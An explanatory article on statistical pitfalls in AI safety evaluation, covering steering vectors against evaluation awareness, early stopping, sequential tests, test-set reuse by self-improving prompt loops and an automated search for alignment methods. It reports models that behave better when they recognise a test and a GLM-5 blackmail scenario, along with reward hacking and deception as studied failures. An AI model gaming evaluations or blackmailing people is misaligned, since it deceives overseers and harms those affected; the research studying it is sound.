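A team at the UK AI Security Institute found that unrelated vectors had large effects in a safety test concerning evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* shows that a steering vector can suppress this awareness. The team tried Anthropic's version of the technique on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail.

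Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that one control vector, built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often said it was in an evaluation. According to the summary, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before relying on them.

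Smith's article concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, but using more of them would be better. It is a mistake to assume that a single unrelated vector has no effect. Testing dozens would show how far an arbitrary vector can move the blackmail rate, and the intended vector would have to move it further.

Anthropic got a different result on one of its own models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card in which one evaluation-awareness vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the other vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects". Because that vector was the strongest of several, a fair comparison would be with the strongest of an equal number of random controls, but the quoted passage doesn't give the number of controls. Both results could be right, since the models differ and a random direction is a different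 kind of control from a contrast between two real sentences.

A reader's quick replication in the comments on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* had mixed results. Reversing the sign of a random vector changed the model's rate of leaking information from 0.78 to 0.62, and reversing the intended vector changed it by the same amount, from 0.72 to 0.88. But in a test where the model could let someone die, reversing the intended vector changed the rate from 0.54 to 0.88, while reversing the random one changed it only from 0.66 to 0.72. A researcher who looked at only one of these measures could have concluded either that the intended vector had a larger effect than a random one or that it did not, depending on the measure.

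### Gates as pass marks on harm

A gate works like a pass mark, but it sets a maximum instead of a minimum. Suppose a variant may lower a capability score by at most 2 points, and the team measures the drop with an error of 2 points. A variant that truly lowers the score by 3 points passes 31% of the time, and its measured drop in those cases averages only 0.7 points. The team would then report a variant with an overstated benefit and an understated drop in capability. The same logic applies to the automated search by Chen and colleagues, which also has a gate.

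Choosing the highest safety score among the variants that pass can make this worse. Stronger steering often increases both the safety effect and the damage to other abilities, so the most effective variants are often close to the limit, where passing depends on luck. Some capability checks are also very small. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* uses a model's score on five simple Python questions to judge whether steering has damaged it too much. A model whose true success rate has fallen from 100% to 80% would still answer all five correctly about a third of the time.

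Gates that require "no significant loss of capability" are especially weak, because a smaller and noisier test makes them easier to pass. Tanboga describes the same error in medicine, where more than half of trials without a significant result report "no difference" or "no benefit" in their abstracts. In one of Tanboga's examples, two trials both have non-significant results, but the one with 400 patients is compatible with anything from a 48% benefit to an 18% harm, while the one with 12,000 rules out any meaningful difference. Tanboga recommends setting the smallest effect that matters in advance and checking whether the whole confidence interval excludes it.

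A capability gate could follow the same rule by requiring the upper end of the interval for the capability loss to be below 2 points. With an error of 2 points and a one-sided 95% limit, the variant that loses 3 points would pass less than 2% of the time, but a completely harmless variant would fail about three quarters of the time. To let harmless variants through 80% of the time, the team would need an error of about 0.8 points, which takes roughly six times as many test questions. That is usually too many to run on all 100 variants, but it may be feasible for the last few.

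A gate also covers only the harms that someone measures. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers have done little to check whether steering damages behaviours related to its target, as opposed to fluency and unrelated abilities. For a vector that increases refusals, one such check is whether the model still answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. But each extra gate can also eliminate good variants by bad luck. A variant that truly loses 1 point on each of five independent measures, with the same limit of 2 points and error of 2 points, would pass all five gates only about 16% of the time.

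## Stopping early and running again

A team can inflate a result even if it tests only one variant. Suppose it runs the variant five times with different seeds and reports only the best run. If the error in each run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of five runs will overstate the true effect by an average of 1.16 × 6, or about 7 points, even if the variant does nothing. The average of the same five runs would be unbiased, with a standard error of 2.7 points. An automated search can produce the same bias by re-running an unchanged model and keeping the higher score.

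Optional stopping, a less obvious version of this, means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. A team might add seeds to a variant that has just missed significance, or stop as soon as a variant looks good. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces criticism of the practice back to a 1940 paper on research into extrasensory perception. It also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to it. In a famous study of "power posing", the researchers checked the effect after each small batch of participants. The lead author, who later disavowed the conclusion, recalled that the checking "seemed like saving money" at the time.

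### Five looks at a 5% test

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false-positive rates for two equally good treatments when researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test as the data accumulate. The chance of at least one significant result is 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate data because each look includes the earlier data.

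These false positives are split evenly between the two treatments, so a team that acts only on improvements would accept a useless variant about 7% of the time with five looks, instead of 2.5% with one.

### Boundaries for planned looks

If the team decides in advance how many times it will look at the data, it can use a stricter threshold at each look and keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. These thresholds form a group-sequential boundary. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes three common ones. Pocock's uses the same threshold every time, which for five looks is a p-value of 0.0158. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and ends at about 0.04. Peto's requires 0.001 at every look but the last, which uses 0.05, and the total false-positive rate stays very close to 5%.

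For a variant with an error of 6 points per run and a look after each of five runs, the average so far would have to reach these values, in points:

| Runs so far | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The team has to choose its boundary before it sees any data. Pocock illustrates the method with a lymphoma trial whose fifth and last analysis gave a p-value of about 0.039. This is above the 0.0158 threshold, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive. The same p-value would just have passed an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, so a researcher who was free to choose the boundary after seeing the data could have reported either conclusion.

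Alpha spending makes the timing of looks more flexible. The team fixes the total amount of data and a function for how much of the 5% chance of a false positive (the alpha) it may have used by each fraction of the data. With the simplest function, it may use 1% by the time it has a fifth of the data, 2% by two fifths, and so on. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the total chance of a false positive up to that point matches the function. A look planned for 50% of the data can then happen at 53%, as long as the results didn't influence the timing.

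Ciolino and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian trial of surgical clot removal after a stroke. The first interim analysis came after a quarter of the 690 planned patients, with a one-sided threshold of 0.0125, a quarter of 0.05. The p-value was 0.004 and the trial stopped.

### Tests as bets

Both methods require a planned maximum. A team that might keep adding seeds indefinitely needs a test that is valid whenever the team stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the variant has no benefit, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. An e-value is the gambler's wealth after the bet. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a version of the e-value that the team updates as data arrive.

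Large wealth is evidence against the hypothesis because, if the hypothesis were true, the game would be fair and no strategy would make money on average. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 and stop on reaching 20. If more than 5% reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. So at most 5% ever reach 20, however long they play. This result, Ville's inequality, lets a team check after every prompt and stop whenever it likes.

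*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simple betting rule to compare a candidate with the current version on the same test items. It ignores every item on which both succeed or both fail. On the remaining items, a candidate that is no better should win at most half the time. The rule starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each remaining item, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. After a win, a win, a loss and a win, the wealth is 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then about 1.69. The rule accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first.

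Eight straight wins give a wealth of 25.6, which is enough. With one early loss, the candidate needs ten wins. Five wins out of five would pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, but only if the team had decided beforehand to stop at five.

The size of the bet strongly affects whether an intervention passes. Consider the earlier two interventions that each add 10 points of safety. The one that helps on 10% of prompts and changes nothing else wins every prompt where the two versions differ, and passes after about 80 prompts. The one that helps on 45% and harms on 35% wins only 56% of the prompts where they differ. When the bet is half the wealth, a candidate has to win more than about 63% of those prompts for its wealth to grow in the long run, so the second intervention would pass at most about a fifth of the time, however many prompts the team used. With a bet of one eighth, it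 would eventually pass, typically after roughly 500 prompts.

Other anytime-valid tests also differ in power. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates decisions about whether to adopt a new robot policy, checking the results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. Two anytime-valid tests had false-positive rates of 0.3% and 0.7%, both far below 5%, but the first detected a true 8-point improvement 61% of the time and the second detected it 86% of the time.

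### PACE and self-improving agents

ZayxShawn designed PACE for self-improving agents, which are programs, built on a language model, that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better. The changes in this case were edits to the agent's instructions, tested on 40 problems. A separate set of 120 problems, not used by the rule, showed whether each accepted change had really helped.

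In one experiment, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a large improvement. Agents that kept every change with a higher score made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these did not help on the separate problems. PACE and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems both accepted only the removal, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from comparing both versions on the same items and requiring strong evidence. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied at random. Agents that kept every change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them useless or harmful, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

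PACE can also miss part of a real gain. When the harmful line was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, agents with PACE gained 14 points on average and those with the simpler rule gained 18.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tests 40 useless changes, PACE may accept up to two on average. The limit also assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning the next item on which the two versions differ, whatever happened on earlier items. Reusing the same 40 problems every round can break this assumption, because the current version was chosen partly because it did well on them. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover this and relies on the experiments. In Hu and Tang's tests of complete runs on reused items, PACE and similar rules did not beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

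### Testing a variant that has already won

The guarantee also fails if the team picks the best of many variants and then tests it on the same data, because this is in effect testing every variant. Suppose there are 100 useless variants, and each has a 50% chance of beating the untreated model on any prompt where the two differ. A variant chosen in advance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. But if the variants' errors are independent and there are enough prompts, the chance that at least one of the 100 reaches it is over 95%.

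The team can fix this simply in either of two ways. It can restart the bet with a wealth of 1 on prompts that played no part in the choice. Or it can keep the old data and apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 2,000, so a variant would need 19 straight wins instead of eight.

The higher threshold, like any correction that counts only the variants in one round, is not enough if the team designs new variants in response to earlier results on the same prompts. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* They tell the agent only which changes passed, and they divide a single 5% error budget among all possible sequences of decisions.

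### A charge for following the leader

de la Peña, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity*, build the correction for selection into the test itself. They consider trials that compare several doses of a drug with one control group while the researchers watch whichever dose is ahead. The question is whether at least one dose beats the control by more than a required margin. The researchers may declare success at any time if

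best measured effect − selection charge − monitoring margin ≥ required effect.

The monitoring margin accounts for the repeated looks, and the selection charge accounts for the freedom to switch to a new leader. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), from the same group, develops the idea behind this charge. Suppose two doses are tied for the most responses, and each has a 50% chance of a response in its next patient. If the researchers had to commit to one dose now, its count would have a 50% chance of rising. If they can wait and follow whichever dose is ahead, the leading count has a 75% chance of rising, because a response to either dose is enough. The charge for this step is the difference, 0.25 of a response. When one dose leads alone, the charge is zero, since no other dose can overtake it in one step. The true response rate is unknown,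 so the method uses the rate that makes the charge largest.

In a simulated example with six doses, the leading dose did 23.15 points better than the control after 216 patients per group. Subtracting the accumulated deductions of about ten responses, or 4.64 points, and the monitoring margin of 13.32 points left 5.19 points, just above the required 5. The dose's true advantage over the control was 20 points, so 5.19 is a cautious lower limit but a poor estimate.

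de la Peña and colleagues then simulated trials in which every dose was worth exactly the required margin, so that any declaration of success was false. Their rule made this mistake in 1.35% of trials, and in 7.26% without the selection charge. A cutoff designed for a single final analysis did so in 24% when the researchers applied it after every patient from the hundredth onwards. The freedom to look at any time reduces power. When the best dose was worth 15 points, their rule succeeded within 500 patients per group in 57% of trials, compared with 84% for a test with five planned looks. Separate e-processes for each dose with a Bonferroni correction did slightly better than the new rule, at 60%.

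The method guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever declaring success if no dose's true effect exceeds the margin. A declared success is therefore evidence that at least one dose exceeds the margin, but it doesn't establish that the leading dose is the best or how good that dose is. The guarantee also assumes that each step adds one new outcome from every dose and from the control, and that no dose is dropped. For yes-or-no outcomes, all of these must be independent. A staged screen drops variants and usually reuses prompts across them, so a safety team would have to adapt the method before relying on it.

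### A valid test with a biased estimate

All of these tests limit how often a team accepts a useless variant, but the effect measured when the test stops is still too high on average. A variant that passes PACE's test with eight straight wins has a measured win rate of 100%, whatever its true rate.

Suppose a team looks at its results at most twice when testing the variant from the previous section, whose true effect is 8 points. The team runs it once, stops if a one-sided 5% test is significant, and otherwise adds four more runs and averages all five. As before, the first run passes 38% of the time, with an average measured effect of 14.0 points when it does. In the other 62% of cases, the five-run average is 7.3 points, slightly too low because the team continues only when the first run is not significant. Over all cases, the average estimate is 9.8 points, compared with the true 8. A stricter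 boundary makes early stops rarer but makes the overestimate larger when they happen. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary in the table, any variant that stopped after one run would have a measured effect of at least 27.4 points.

Robertson and colleagues describe the same pattern in clinical trials, which tend to overestimate the effect when they stop early and underestimate it when they continue. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look and an O'Brien-Fleming threshold. About 5% stopped early, and in those trials the true risk reduction was roughly two thirds of the measured one. Their median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 in trials that ran to completion and found a significant benefit. Raising the stopping threshold from 2 standard errors to 3 only reduced the overestimate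 from 15.7 points to 14.5.

Early stopping may not cause all of the overestimate. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) cites work by Freidlin and Korn, who found that trials stopped early usually don't overestimate the effect much more than comparable fixed-size trials with positive results. Liu and Garrison's simulations partly support this. The trials that stopped early had recorded a median of 72 events, such as blood clots, compared with 194 in the completed trials, and the number of events was the main determinant of the overestimate.

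In simulations by Shin and colleagues, a test that limited false positives to 10% at any stopping time still gave biased averages. The average for the option that the test was meant to favour was too high, and the average for its comparator was too low, whether or not the two options differed. In a safety screen, the same rule would make the variant look too safe and the untreated model too harmful, and both errors would inflate the estimated effect.

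Ramdas and colleagues also describe confidence sequences, intervals that a team can recalculate after every run. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true effect, so they remain valid even if the team uses the results to decide when to stop. However, they are wider than ordinary intervals.

To get an unbiased estimate, the team can use the sequential test to decide whether to keep the variant and then estimate its effect from new runs. It could also always finish the five planned runs, even after an early pass, so that their average is unbiased over all cases. But if the team published only the variants that passed after one run, their five-run averages would still come to about 9.2 points instead of 8.

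A team can avoid most of the bias by stopping when the score is precise enough rather than when it looks good. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the interval around a score is narrow enough, for example 5 points wide. In nine test settings, the tool cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

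However, precision depends partly on the score, because the interval around a harmful-response rate is narrower when the rate is close to zero. A test that by chance starts with no harmful answers can therefore end too soon. To avoid missing rare events, the tool treats the interval as five times wider whenever the measured rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so they did not test this safeguard, but Pilditch examines it in a separate analysis.

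## Reusing one test set over many rounds

In the running example, the team has all 100 variants before it sees any scores. Many searches instead run in rounds, scoring a few variants, using the results to design the next ones, and scoring those on the same selection set. Prompt optimisers and self-improving agents usually work this way, and so does a researcher who keeps adjusting a steering vector until it does well on the same 100 prompts.

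### How a search learns its test items

A team can learn about a test's hidden answers from total scores alone, because each score contains a little information about them. Suppose a team wants a filter that labels messages as harmful or harmless, and tests it on 100 messages whose correct labels are hidden. The team submits 100 sets of random labels and notes each score. It then flips every label in the sets that scored below 50% and combines all 100 sets by majority vote. The combined labels will be right for about 79% of the test messages, but the same procedure would do no better than chance on new messages.

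The one-shot formula for the winner's curse gives a much smaller figure. The best of 100 random sets scores 62.5% on average, which is 2.51 standard errors above chance, with a standard error of 5 points. The formula assumes that each variant's score is unbiased until the team picks a winner. But the combined labels' score is already biased before then, because the team built them from earlier scores on the same messages.

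An ordinary search unintentionally acts much like this filter when it keeps a change that happened to suit the test items and builds on it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the result in machine-learning competitions, where a team's score on the public leaderboard can keep rising while its model gets no better.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops a theory of the problem and a partial remedy. If an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so 1,000 questions need about three times as much data as ten. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the simple safe method is to use new data for each one, and 1,000 questions then need a hundred times as much data as ten.

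Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set, the data kept back for testing. The program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The noise limits each holdout item's influence on the output, so the analyst can't learn the items' quirks. The analyst can then use the holdout set to answer a huge number of questions, as long as the number of times they overfit the training data grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of holdout items.

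The guarantees need far more data than most safety tests have. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives a formula for the number of items needed by a simpler method that adds noise to every answer. For 80 scores, each accurate to within 5 points, the formula gives thousands of items even after later improvements. This is only a rough estimate because the formula omits a constant factor. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem in searches over prompts and programs.

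### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing a test set in a simple self-improvement loop. A Qwen model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, it receives the current instruction (the incumbent), a description of the task and four mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on the selection set and replaces the incumbent if the best new version scores higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. The selection set stays the same for up to 20 rounds, and Hu and Tang use 600 held-out items to measure an instruction's true accuracy.

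The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items as well. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over the average candidate in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

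Hu and Tang then wrote down a design and five hypotheses before running a second study, with eight seeds per condition and 600 new held-out items. In the first study, the mistakes shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave it more varied feedback. They fixed this flaw by drawing the mistakes from a separate pool. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in points. The gap is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

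| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

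Using 16 times as many items cut the standard error of a score to a quarter. The gap fell to a quarter on GSM8K and to roughly a twelfth on TREC. Both results are in the range the one-shot formula predicts, which is a fall by a factor of 4 if the candidates hardly differ and up to 16 if they differ a lot. The formula is therefore still a rough guide to the effect of a larger test, but it doesn't account for how the bias grows over rounds. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

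### Results that went against expectation

A larger selection set should produce better instructions as well as less inflated scores. It produced better instructions on TREC, where the real gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. No condition there gained more than 3.1 points, and a larger selection set can't help much when there are few improvements to find.

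A drop in performance seen in the exploratory runs also failed to replicate. With 16 items, greedy loops on Banking77 had ended 5.4 points worse than they started, which seemed to match ZayxShawn's finding that greedy acceptance accumulates harmful changes. That drop came from three seeds and was not significant. In the second study, the average loss was 0.6 points, and only four of eight seeds ended worse than they started. The selection scores still rose by 12.5 points, even though the loops made no real progress.

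Hu and Tang tested a stricter acceptance rule, a Bayesian gate that estimates each candidate's real effect from its score and from the effects of candidates in a pilot. The gate accepts the best candidate only if its estimated effect is positive. Surprisingly, with 16 items, loops with this gate ended 2.1 points below greedy loops on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). They did worst on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run.

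Another rule, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. With 16 items, each half has only eight, and after the first round the confirming half has already been used. An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC. It accepted almost no candidates, and so missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain for the two models.

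The same gate had looked useful when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The gate did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance.

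### A lucky incumbent as a threshold

Hu and Tang suggest that stricter rules add so little when the items are reused because of an effect they call lock-in. A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. If the incumbent won partly by luck, that luck lowers the measured gain of every later candidate, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter without anyone changing the rule.

Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 62.5%, which would typically give it 10 of 16 items right, but it won with 12. A challenger with a true accuracy of 70% now needs 13 to replace it. If the challenger's errors are unrelated to the incumbent's, it will reach 13 about 25% of the time. Had the incumbent scored 10, the challenger would need only 11, which it would reach about 66% of the time. Lock-in blocks some real improvements, but it also blocks harmful changes, which are more common than improvements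 in these loops. Lock-in is weaker if the challenger is a close rewrite of the incumbent, because the same chance successes then tend to raise both scores.

Some of the data fit this account. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gain by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the normal model's 9.0. Changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated theirs by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model, which assumes new items in each round. Hu and Tang made this comparison after seeing the results, and although the model matched the first-round average closely, it was off by several points in individual settings.

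The evidence that lock-in blocks many real improvements is weaker. In the exploratory runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the held-out items, the share fell only from 50% to 16%. But nearly all of these late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not be real.

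The most direct test of lock-in is to draw new selection items in every round, so that the incumbent no longer benefits from a lucky score in an earlier round. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three seeds, and it did not raise the final gain. They present lock-in as a possible mechanism and don't claim to have isolated it.

### Reported and real gains in two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two published optimisers, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do the tasks. Both optimisers use a validation set as the selection set. GEPA has a language model reflect on mistakes and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 generates a set of instructions at the start and searches among them using the validation set.

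The table compares the gain in points on that set with the gain on 600 held-out items. It includes greedy loops in which the same newer model rewrote an instruction that was already good. The GEPA runs marked "strong start" began from a program that GEPA had already optimised and had a larger budget than the others.

| Search | Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
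|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Greedy loop, strong start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
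| Greedy loop, strong start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The rows with strong starts are the most worrying, because a team that has already done some tuning is in the same position. From those starts, the scores GEPA uses for selection showed a further 25 points of improvement on both tasks, almost all of it inflation. These figures don't describe GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

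The larger validation set made GEPA's reports much more accurate but did not clearly improve its programs. Each run had a fixed number of item scorings, so GEPA could search far more with a small validation set. When Hu and Tang extended the TREC runs to 2,250 scorings, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 validation items, for a real gain of 18.5 points, and nine programs with 256 items, for a real gain of 19.0 points. MIPROv2 had almost the same proposed instructions in both conditions, so the larger set could only help it choose among them. Its real gain on TREC doubled with the larger set.

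### An audit with unused items

Hu and Tang's most useful recommendation is to set aside some items before the search starts and, after it ends, score only the starting and final instructions on them. With 64 items this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates.

Across 151 such loops, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. The error was 10.7 points with 16 items and 4.4 points with 128. The real gain averaged 6.2 points, so a 64-item audit is often too imprecise to show whether a typical gain is real. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

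An audit is less valuable when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was only 1.8 points too high, and its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit.

The audit items stay fresh only if nobody uses the result to revise the intervention. A team that dislikes its audit score, changes the instruction and audits again on the same 64 items has started another round of selection. The audit items also need to differ from the items used for selection. Hu and Tang later found that 12 of their 600 held-out TREC questions appeared word for word in the pool from which they drew selection items. Removing them did not change the main results.

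### How far this applies to safety

TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K are not safety tasks. A program can check their answers exactly, while most safety scores depend on a judge model. Hu and Tang also tested only instructions, not agents, steering vectors or safety fine-tunes. Their gap of 13 to 20 points therefore does not predict the gap in a safety screen with 16 prompts, and stricter acceptance rules might do better where the test is larger or the proposals differ in quality.

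The cause of the bias does carry over to safety screening, since the bias requires only noisy scores and a search that responds to them. An audit on unused items also works for any measure. But a safety search can overfit to the judge as well as to the test items, and new prompts scored by the same judge won't reveal that. A safety team would therefore need to check part of its audit with another judge or with people.

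### Other audits of self-improving systems

Other audits from 2026 also found that reported gains can shrink or vanish under better tests, for several reasons. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied searches that rewrite an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model), using 89 computer-terminal tasks and three models. Much of the apparent benefit of evolving the harness came from making more attempts at each task. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the evolving harness solved 79.0% of the tasks, while the original harness, run five times, solved 82.0%.

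Wang and colleagues then evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain was zero, although a test with 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points. The results were better in long games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting the agent revise its harness during play raised one model's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and another's from 21.1 to 38.2. The aim there was to do well on each game, so the gain did not have to transfer to new tasks.

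*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. One method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. When the tasks were shuffled, the same method lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The notes also made results less repeatable in 17 of 24 comparisons, though each comparison rested on only three runs. The outcome of a search can therefore also depend on task order, and repeated runs in the same order would not reveal this.

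Faulty test items can mislead a search too. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* examined 74 tasks that agents often failed and found benchmark problems in all of them, so an agent that learns from these failures may learn the wrong lesson. The tasks were chosen for their high failure rates, so they don't show how common such faults are.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model the same tests as models trained on their own answers. The untrained model took one test of 200 maths problems twice, giving one answer per problem at temperature 0. It solved nine problems only the first time and six only the second. They also checked a common measure of new ability, the share of problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solves at least once afterwards. The untrained model scored 28% on this measure in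 one comparison. Requiring two successes reduced that to zero, but the average across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself was still 5.8%.

The study by Xu and colleagues includes a small safety test. With ten prompts, self-training seemed to lower the model's refusal rate by 10 points, but with 50 prompts the drop disappeared. Three repeats of the test then gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The second drop was statistically significant, and a team that had run only that repeat would have reported that self-training damages safety. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points.

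## An automated search for alignment training methods

The largest published search of this kind for safety interventions appeared in August 2026. Chen and colleagues had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in a small open model. The agents tried 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues took more precautions than most teams do, but they made several selections between the first score and the published results, which inflated some of the published figures but not others.

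### From write-up to leaderboard

Five agents work on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the scores of all methods so far. It then writes a short paper describing the method it wants to try, including the training objective, data and settings. The system freezes this write-up before training starts, so the agent can't change its account of the method after seeing the score. One monitor, also built on Claude, rejects code that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model, and another checks that the code matches the write-up.

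Neither freezing the write-ups nor checking the code selects methods by their scores, so neither step adds inflation. The frozen write-ups also give readers a record of every method the agents tried, which is rare. But they don't commit Chen and colleagues in advance to reporting a particular method, and freezing a description doesn't reduce the role of luck in the winner's score.

The agent then trains one model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tests the model on three to five benchmarks, averaging about 200 items each, and calculates the share of the safety gap closed on each benchmark. The method's score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A gate removes methods that damage general capabilities too much, and a leaderboard ranks the rest. The table gives the number of methods and the winning scores from the paper's first version,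 *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Winner's score (% of gap closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96 |
| Deception | 162 | 82 |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79 |
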